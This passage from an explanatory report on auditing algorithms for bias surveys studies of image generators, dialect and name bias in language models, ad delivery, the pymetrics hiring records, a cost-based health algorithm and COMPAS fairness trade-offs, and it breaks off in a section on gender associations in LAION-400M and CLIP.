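### Image generators and neutral prompts

Auditors test an image generator by giving it the same request many times and counting who appears, because no single image is the correct answer. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood on January 28, 2026. Four prompts asked for a photorealistic picture of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone". Each generator received each prompt 400 times, producing 3,200 images in total, and software labelled the people in them.

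| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The pooled result, 38.5 percent men, does not represent either generator. Balestri's use of several prompts also matters, because an auditor who had tried only "someone" would have concluded that both generators favour women.

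DeepFace labelled 96.4 percent of the people white. It labelled no one Black in 1,600 images from Gemini, and 38 people Black in GPT's images. DeepFace had found more men in LAION-5B than another tool did, so that tendency could not explain why Gemini drew so many women. The race labels are more doubtful, because DeepFace called nearly everyone Gemini drew white, although Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged 5.1 on a ten-point scale of skin tone, near the middle. Make-up and lighting also affect the measured skin tone.

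An auditor has to say what a fair mix would be before calling these results biased. An even split between men and women is easy to defend, but for race the auditor could choose equal shares, the makeup of the world's population or that of the user's country. A result of 96 percent white would fail the first two standards but might meet the third in some countries.

### The ethics of building a test set

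A balanced test set needs many pictures of people who are scarce in existing collections, and those people may not want to be in it. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues examined this problem by building their own test set, CelebSET, which contains pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups in *Gender Shades*. Because the source collection had far fewer pictures of Black celebrities, each of those pictures was twice as likely to end up in the test set as a picture of a white celebrity. Balancing the set therefore put more of the privacy risk on Black celebrities.

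Consent is hard to obtain. The celebrities had not agreed to be in a face recognition dataset, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them. Letting people opt out helps only those who know they are included, and each removal makes new results less comparable with old ones. The problem is worse for private individuals. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs whose licences allowed reuse, but the people pictured had never agreed to this use.

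Balancing a test set on some characteristics can leave others unbalanced. In CelebSET, the lighter-skinned women were 32 years old on average and the darker-skinned men were 41, so a gap in a system's results between these groups could partly reflect age.

Companies may also fix only what auditors test. On CelebSET, the gap in gender classification accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, whose gender classifiers had been publicly audited. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit. But when the Microsoft and Amazon products estimated age, their gaps were about 29 points. A company can also train on a published test set, which makes its later scores on that set meaningless. NIST prevents this by keeping its photographs private, but outsiders then cannot repeat its tests.

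Raji and colleagues also question whether performance on some tasks should be improved at all. Software that labels gender can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed, and an audit that asks only for equal accuracy may make the task seem acceptable. Several legislative proposals at the time treated good audit results as a condition for allowing face recognition. Raji and colleagues objected that a good result on a few groups and tasks is not enough to justify using a product, although a bad result can justify stopping it.

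## Paired tests that change one detail about a person

A paired test changes only one detail, such as the name on a résumé or the dialect of a sentence. If the system consistently responds differently to the two versions, the change must be the cause. An audit that compares different people leaves room for other explanations, such as the regional differences between speakers in the speech recognition audit by Koenecke and colleagues.

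### What the auditor has to hold fixed

The auditor should use the same wording, settings and model version for both copies and send them at about the same time. Each copy needs a fresh session, so that the first answer cannot influence the second. If the system compares two applicants directly, the auditor also has to swap their order, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor needs many pairs and averages the results:

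- average effect = sum of (score for version A − score for version B) ÷ number of pairs

Researchers often divide this average by the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from pair to pair. The result is a form of Cohen's d. If the average difference is 0.2 points on a five-point scale and the standard deviation is 0.5, d is 0.4. A large d means the effect is consistent, but it may still be too small to matter. A system that takes about a tenth of a point off nearly every résumé with a certain kind of name would have a very large d, even though the deduction might change few decisions.

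A dialect is harder to vary than a name, because the auditor has to rewrite the whole sentence. Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, interviewed Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, who gave ten models the same sentences in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked how each model would describe the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Abdullah argued that any difference had to come from the dialect because the sentences all meant the same thing, but this holds only if the translations are exact. A model might also react to any unfamiliar spelling or grammar, whoever uses it, so a careful auditor also tests other non-standard text.

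### Search advertisements beside people's names

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether searches for names associated with Black people brought up more ads that hinted at a criminal record. Many of the ads came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some were neutral, while others asked whether the person had been arrested. The arrest ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name.

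Sweeney took 63 first names from two earlier studies and personal observation, including the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study. Web searches for these first names produced 2,184 full names of real people. Among the people whose photographs Sweeney could find, 88 percent of those with Black-associated names appeared Black, and 96 percent of those with white-associated names appeared white. In September and October 2012, Sweeney searched for every full name on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried ads from Google, and cleared the browser's history and cookies each time.

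| Website and type of name | Names searched | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, Black-associated | 835 | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters, white-associated | 1,349 | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google, Black-associated | 835 | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google, white-associated | 1,349 | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Both differences were statistically significant. (Elsewhere the paper gives 544 arrest ads on Reuters, not 599, apparently because it omits one ad text that appeared 55 times.) If a neutral ad counts as the favourable outcome, the impact ratio is 0.78 on Reuters and 0.43 on Google. Both are below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, although that rule applies to employment, not advertising.

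The percentages are shares of the company's ads, not of searches, and on Google those ads rarely appeared for white-associated names. Counted by search, there were about 40 arrest ads for every 100 Black-associated names and about 4 for every 100 white-associated names. This larger gap is harder to interpret because the two groups of people differed in other ways. For example, among the names from a people-search site, people with white-associated first names had a larger online presence on average.

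Some names did not follow the pattern. On Reuters, 81 percent of the company's ads for people called Dustin, a white-associated name, suggested an arrest, compared with 25 percent for Imani, a Black-associated name.

Sweeney's test was not strictly paired, because the two groups of names differed in surname as well as first name. That matters because Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it assigned ad texts to groups of surnames, not first names. A stricter test would have paired different first names with the same surname, but Sweeney needed real people's names because the ads were tied to exact full names.

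The study also could not identify who was responsible. Google let advertisers supply several ad texts for one search and learned to show the one that attracted the most clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest ads for Black-associated names, or it might have supplied the same ads for every name and the public might have clicked the arrest ads more often when the name sounded Black.

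### Separating the platform from the advertiser

Later auditors dealt with this problem by buying the ads themselves. Advertising remained a fairly small part of the field. Bandy counted 12 advertising audits among the 62 in the review, compared with 25 of search engines.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, bought pairs of ads on Facebook and LinkedIn. Each pair advertised similar jobs at two employers, one of which had a higher share of men in that job. One pair sought delivery drivers for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, which has a higher share of women. The auditors chose the same target audience and budget for both ads and ran them at the same time, so both faced similar competition from other advertisers, and any difference in who saw them could not come from the advertiser's targeting.

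The auditors also chose jobs with similar requirements, so that differences in qualifications could not justify a gender skew. If Facebook shows an ad for lorry drivers mostly to men, it can reply that more men have the required licence. It cannot give that reply for delivery jobs at Domino's and Instacart, yet it showed the Domino's ad to a higher share of men than the Instacart ad. The auditors found gender skews of this kind on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

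This design shows that the platform's delivery system produced the skew, but not why. Only the company could readily determine whether the system was responding to users' past clicks or to something else.

### Dialect and judgements about the speaker

Sociolinguists have long used the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, and tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

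The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The adjectives came from surveys conducted since 1933 in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that survey respondents chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

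When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, the models' descriptions were much more positive, so an auditor who asked only about race would have missed the bias against speakers of the dialect. Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model what to say, may explain part of the difference. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives associated with African Americans averaged 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which had received such training. The averages for speakers of the dialect were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant.

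The study also gave the models invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said.

| Outcome | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| Death sentence instead of life, for murder | 22.8% | 27.7% |

These rates combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets whose meanings differed between the two dialects. The second set is more realistic because people who speak different dialects often discuss different subjects, but differences in content may explain some of the gap. Hofmann and colleagues analysed the two sets separately and found consistent results overall. They also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

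All of these models are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models still gave the tweets in African American English worse ratings, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together, although this increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than an audit that scores them one at a time would suggest.

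The two studies seem to disagree about whether mentioning the group helps, but they mentioned it in different ways. Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps when they told the model which dialect a particular tweet was in, while Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general. A model may have learned to describe a group politely without learning to treat its members' writing equally.

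Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did so less reliably when the model compared them side by side.

### Accents in spoken requests

Some models now take speech directly as input, so a speaker's accent can affect the answer even if the model recognizes every word correctly. Auditors can test this by having people with different accents read the same text aloud. The speakers' voices and recording conditions also differ, so these tests isolate a single detail less well than changing the name on a résumé does.

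*VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' answers varied with the speaker's accent on five kinds of task. In recordings from 24 speakers with different first languages, the average variation score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed a job candidate. An auditor who tested only candidate reviews would have found less bias than one who tested any of the other four tasks. The models ranked similarly on a second set of recordings, with a correlation of 0.76.

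An audit's results can also depend on how the answers are scored. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used another model as a judge to rate the helpfulness of answers to people with six accents. LFM2-Audio's answers to the best-served accent, Southern British, averaged 0.59 points higher than its answers to the worst-served, Eastern European. The largest gap for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14 points. But when the judge had to pick the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The models were also about equally polite to everyone, with ties in 88 percent of comparisons for respectfulness, so a speaker who got worse advice would have had little reason to suspect it.

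### Résumés that differ only in the name

The results for résumés conflict. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked models whether to interview applicants and added details that a real employer might include. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones without names.

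| Audit | Result for gender | Result for race |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Women scored higher | Black men scored lower |
| Karvonen and Marks | Women favoured in realistic prompts | Black applicants favoured in realistic prompts |
| *Fairness Is Not Enough* | Varied by model and résumé | Varied by model and résumé |

An and colleagues estimated that the bias could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points, while Karvonen and Marks found differences in interview rates of up to 12 percent.

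The disagreement is partly due to differences between the models. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a name, whether male or female, and a Claude model scored a well-qualified human resources résumé higher when it had one. A DeepSeek model scored the same human resources résumé higher only when the name was female. The nameless version matters because the Gemini model lowered its scores for Black, Hispanic and white names alike, so an auditor who compared only Black names with white ones might have concluded that names had no effect.

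Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that prompts matter, because they changed the prompt while using the same models. A simple instruction to avoid bias worked well in a test with little context, but failed once they added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. A model that appears unbiased when tested with a short, artificial prompt may therefore still show bias in real use.

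The choice of names could also contribute. If an audit uses only a few names, one that the model associates with a celebrity or a profession can distort the result, as Dustin and Imani departed from the pattern in Sweeney's ads. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reduces this risk by using 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives men and women of the same racial group the same surname. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) also varies the jobs. It creates four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total, and the two applicants in a pair differ only in whether the name is distinctively Black or white.

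Finally, the audits used different tasks, and scoring applicants, deciding whether to interview them and ranking them may not reveal the same bias. None of these audits varied the models, prompts, names and tasks together, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the differences in results. But the results are enough to reject any general claim that language models favour either white or Black applicants. Each finding applies to the model, prompt and résumés tested.

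### Choosing the comparison

A pair that differs in only one word can still give a misleading result. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) studies a common test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same statement about two groups. It gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, in which a number closer to zero means the model assigns the words a higher probability.

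| Statement | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| are good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| are bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

An auditor who tested only the first statement would conclude that the model associates girls with being good at maths. The second statement would suggest that it associates girls with being bad at maths. The model finds both statements more probable after "Girls", so neither comparison alone reveals what it associates with mathematical ability. Stepanova and colleagues subtract one difference from the other:

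- bias score = −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15

The positive result means that, relative to girls, the model links boys more with being good at maths than with being bad at it. Across nine model configurations and four languages, 17 to 30 percent of the stereotypes produced this kind of contradiction.

The same problem could affect one of the findings on dialect. Hofmann and colleagues reported that models were less likely to associate speakers of African American English with any occupation at all. That could reflect a learned association between the dialect and being less employable, or the models may have assigned more probability to a different kind of word after the tweet. This objection applies less to another of their findings, that the occupations the models linked more strongly with the dialect also tended to be less prestigious.

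An auditor of a hiring tool can apply the same idea by asking the model both whether to interview each applicant and whether to reject them. If a name makes a "yes" answer more likely for both questions, the result shows a tendency to agree rather than a preference for the applicant.

### What a name stands for

A name can signal class as well as race. In the United States, some distinctively Black names are more common in poorer families, so a model that gives applicants with those names lower scores may be responding partly to class. An auditor can test for this by comparing names associated with different social backgrounds within each racial group. The harm to an applicant is the same either way, but the cause affects what the developer needs to fix.

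Some names are also weak signals of race. Among the people whose photographs Sweeney could classify, only 10 of the 21 called Jamal and 9 of the 18 called Leroy appeared Black. If a model makes similarly uncertain guesses, a test with such names may understate how differently it treats applicants whose race is clear from the rest of the résumé. *Bias in the Tails* therefore describes its categories as what a name signals, not as applicants' true race or gender.

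### From a model to a hiring process

An employer's system may hide names, give the model more information than an auditor's prompt does, use a model that its supplier has modified, or pass the scores to a recruiter who ignores them. A paired test of the model alone therefore cannot show how many applicants missed out on a job because of bias. Measuring that requires records of real decisions.

The effect also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose a model's bias lowers one group's interview rate by 3 percentage points. If the other group's rate is 50 percent, the impact ratio is 47 ÷ 50, or 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. If the other group's rate is 10 percent, the ratio is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70, which would call for scrutiny. An auditor who can test the employer's whole system, with its own prompts and cut-off, can measure the impact ratio directly.

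## Audits based on records of real decisions

Records of real decisions show what happened to the people a system assessed. If they also include later outcomes, an auditor can check whether the decisions were right. Organisations rarely release such records.

### Screening applicants with games

The company pymetrics screens job applicants by how they play online games, which measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, pymetrics asks at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role to play. It then trains a classifier to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. An applicant who plays like the staff gets a score closer to 1, and the model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5. The average position receives 2,404 applications, so an employer is unlikely to consider people the model does not recommend.

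Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Models from pymetrics had screened all of the applications. Earlier researchers had studied hiring software at single employers, but none had followed the same applicants across many employers.

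### One position at a time

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, every group passed the four-fifths rule. When they tested each position separately, many positions failed it.

| Group | Selection rate, pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
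| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

Each pooled ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for white applicants. The paper also gives lower aggregate ratios, such as 0.84 for Black applicants, which seem to be averages across positions. These are also above 0.8. The percentages in the last column are shares of the positions with enough race data to test, not of all 1,746.

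Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling misapplies the US guidelines, which are meant to show whether a particular employer discriminates in filling a particular job. A vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend equal numbers of men and women overall.

Pooling can hide a problem even when the same group does worse in every position. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

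| Position | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 90 of 100 (90%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0.78 for group B |
| Finance | 135 of 300 (45%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.67 for group B |
| Total | 225 of 400 (56%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.94 for group A |

Each job fails the rule for group B, and both gaps are statistically significant. The combined total passes, and group B appears slightly favoured, because most of its members applied for the warehouse job, where most applicants are accepted.

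The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives a different example, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. The results show little sign of such complete reversals. Only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so few can have strongly favoured Black applicants over them. More probably, positions with small gaps diluted those with large ones, and differences in where people applied accounted for the rest of the effect.

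Even pooling by type of occupation hid most of the adverse impact. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, but this group contained only about ten positions.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, 26 percent of their total, to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. Asian applicants sent 115,317, or 15 percent of their total, to positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants. These percentages are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI describes them as shares of applicants. About 31 percent of Black applicants and 19 percent of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their own group.

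These figures count everyone who applied to such a position, including people the model recommended. A better measure of the harm is how many more recommendations each group would have received if the model had recommended its members at the same rate as the most selected group. Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations (7.5 percent of their applications), and Asian applicants 29,320 more (3.8 percent).

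Comparing applicants by sex alone revealed little adverse impact, with 17 positions showing it against women and one against men. But when applicants were compared by race and sex together, 44 percent of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35 percent of applications from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Part of the increase probably comes from the method, because each group is compared with the one that has the highest selection rate, and dividing applicants into more and smaller groups tends to raise that rate.

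### Hundreds of tests and missing answers

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some gaps due to chance. If each test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, testing 772 fair positions would produce about 39 false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5 percent.

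The auditor first calculates a p-value for each position, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold:

- threshold = 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests

The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with all those ranked before it. Suppose five of ten positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and the other five have p-values above 0.05. The first five thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. Only the first three positions are significant, although five would have passed the usual cutoff of 0.05.

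The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and against Asian applicants from 75 to 47. The uncorrected counts (17.6 and 8.5 percent of the positions tested) may still matter legally, because a regulator can investigate one employer without testing hundreds of others.

Missing data is a bigger problem. About 60 percent of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which excluded about half of the positions. The missing applicants and positions could only add to their counts, so they expect the counts to be too low. The percentages are not necessarily too low, because employers who let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those who did not, and the untested positions could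 be better or worse than the tested ones.

Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States, and London is the most common city in the data. For jobs that US law does not cover, the four-fifths rule is only a convenient standard.

### Rejected everywhere

The records link each person's applications, so Bommasani and colleagues could count the people pymetrics rejected from every position they applied for, an outcome they call "systemic rejection". This happened to 10 percent of people who applied for four positions and 4 percent of the 522 who applied for exactly ten, or only about 21 people.

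To judge whether these rates were high, the researchers calculated how often people would be rejected everywhere if the decisions were independent, by multiplying the rejection rates of the individual positions. If every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, for example, the chance of four rejections out of four would be 0.418⁴, or about 3 percent, and the chance of ten out of ten would be about 0.02 percent. For every number of applications, people were actually rejected everywhere more often than the researchers had calculated.

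Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so several employers may judge a person by a single session of play. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, although few applicants were assessed by the same model twice.

It is unrealistic to expect independent decisions, however, because some applicants are more suitable than others, and employers who chose well without any shared software would still tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues respond by citing an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment closely matched the calculation for independent decisions. But the experimenters had deliberately made the résumés equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about which were weak. The comparison cannot rule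 out that many of the people pymetrics repeatedly rejected were poor matches for the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' suitability.

A simulation gives more direct evidence. Algorithms give the same answer to the same input, so the researchers could find out how applicants would have done elsewhere, which is impossible with human recruiters. When pymetrics ran 495 models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. The researchers then limited each applicant to models that shared applicants with the models that had actually assessed them. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

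### Two earlier studies that found no problem

pymetrics had already published reassuring results. Its own researchers studied 60 jobs at 26 North American employers, with about 400,000 candidates. The impact ratio for Black candidates compared with white ones averaged 0.93 across the jobs. An average that high can include individual jobs below 0.8, and the study did not compare Asian candidates with white ones.

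The company also paid for an audit, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. In the summer of 2020 they examined the source code and seven completed models, and had full data for one. They wanted to know whether the software tested each new model against the four-fifths rule before release, and whether anyone could evade the test.

The auditors found that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They fed the software manipulated data about an employer's staff, but could not produce a biased model without the software flagging it. A pymetrics data scientist could have uploaded a model without testing it, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

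The audit can be correct about the software even though many positions later showed adverse impact. The software tested each model on a group of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each racial group. The people who apply for a particular job may play differently, so a model that passes the test can still fail in use. Wilson and colleagues warned that the test group might not be representative. They expected pymetrics to catch such failures by rechecking its models on real applicants, but they did not audit those checks. They had also agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, examine intersectional groups, or test whether the games predict performance at work.

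An employer who read only that pymetrics had passed an independent audit could easily have missed these limits. Sarah Bana, who worked on the 2026 study, told Matty Smith in *Q&A* (2026) that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice because its published audits had found no measurable bias.

### The terms that protected the research

Both university teams had contracts with pymetrics. For the 2020 audit, the company paid Northeastern University the full grant before seeing the findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems. The lead auditor agreed not to work for the company's competitors, according to Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits*, which reproduces the contract. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the audit team states that these employees did not alter the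 audit's methods or results.

Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with pymetrics gave them data but no payment. The company had 30 days to review each paper before publication and could remove only its confidential information. It could delay publication for up to 30 more days to apply for patents, but could not edit or veto the findings. If the findings were negative, the company could start correcting the problems and have the paper describe its efforts. The researchers were neither internal auditors, because pymetrics had not hired them, nor fully external ones, because they had a contract with the company.

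The agreement had drawbacks for science. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when the agreement ended, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Either side could also have cancelled the agreement with 30 days' notice. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026), who reported the results in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

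### What the hiring records leave out

The pymetrics records do not show what causes the gaps. Bana suspects that the games pick up behaviour that varies with race. She mentions a game that measures risk tolerance with balloons, and a friend's observation that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. She adds that the models learn from each employer's current staff, who are probably not very diverse. Neither explanation has been tested on this data.

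The records also end with the recommendation and do not show whom the employers hired or how well anyone would have done the job. Auditors therefore cannot use them to determine whether an employer could justify a model with adverse impact. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* proposes a way to compare people at equal risk, but the method requires a recorded outcome, which analysts do not always have. Hospitals and courts do record outcomes, though these can be misleading too.

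### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used algorithm's risk scores with records of the patients' health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

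The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems used that prediction as a measure of need. But Black patients' care costs less than that of equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. For example, if two people have the same illnesses, one might see specialists regularly and have care that costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and has care that costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both amounts perfectly will still put the first person ahead for extra help.

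According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the algorithm's bias would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The algorithm was therefore excluding more than half of the Black patients who would otherwise have qualified.

The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, so an auditor who checked only whether it did its stated task would have missed the bias. The auditors found the bias only when they compared the scores with a different outcome, illness.

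The manufacturer confirmed the result on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than 80 percent on one measure. The fix was relatively simple because the auditors had found the cause of the bias, whereas Bommasani and colleagues had no comparable explanation to give pymetrics.

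### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

Auditors can also disagree about what counts as bias when they have the same records. The COMPAS tool scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime, and some US courts consult it when deciding bail and sentences. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They checked who was charged with a new crime within two years, and counted medium and high scores as "higher risk".

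| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not charged again | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those charged again | 28% | 48% |
| Charged again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people who were not charged again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone. COMPAS did fairly well on that measure, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants labelled higher risk were charged again.

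Both sides' figures were correct. When two groups are charged again at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both measures. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will be charged again. In each group, a tool gives a higher-risk label to 60 percent of those who will be charged again, and 60 percent of its higher-risk labels are correct.

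| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be charged again | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled higher risk | 50 | 20 |
| – of whom charged again | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| – of whom not charged again | 20 | 8 |
| False alarm rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The higher-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to receive it, the kind of gap ProPublica objected to. To equalise the false alarm rates at 40 percent, the tool would have to wrongly label 32 people in group B instead of 8. Then only 12 of its 44 higher-risk labels in that group, or 27 percent, would be correct.

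The general relationship is:

- false alarm rate = [r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − c) ÷ c] × d

Here r is the share of the group who will be charged again, c is the share of higher-risk labels that are correct, and d is the share of those charged again whom the tool labels higher risk. If two groups have the same c and d but different r, their false alarm rates must also differ, unless every higher-risk label is correct. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

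A more accurate tool can shrink the gap, so the arithmetic does not justify every gap. If c and d were both 90 percent in the example, the false alarm rates would be 10 and 2.5 percent, and the gap would fall from 30 points to 7.5. The arithmetic also does not settle which measure matters more. A judge needs to know what a score means, while a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about being wrongly labelled dangerous. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before looking at the results, and explain the choice.

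All the COMPAS figures also depend on criminal charges, which are used to measure crime much as cost was used to measure illness. Police do not catch everyone who commits a crime, and they may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. If Black defendants were more likely to be charged for the same behaviour, some of the higher-risk labels counted as correct would reflect policing rather than a greater tendency to commit crime, and equal accuracy at predicting charges would not reveal that bias.

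## Whether biased data produces biased models

A dataset full of stereotypes or abuse makes AI systems worse only if models learn from that material. To test whether they do, some researchers compare patterns in a dataset with patterns in models trained on it, while others compare models trained on different datasets. The best evidence about cause comes from training models that differ only in their data, but training is expensive, so researchers mostly do this with small models.

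### Gender in LAION-400M and in the models

After labelling nearly every person in LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues checked whether the dataset's gender imbalances reappear in models. They used about 2,600 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each category, they took the images whose captions contained the word, kept those showing only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women.

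They then measured the same leaning in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, using the models' scores for how similar a word is to a picture:

- gender association = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

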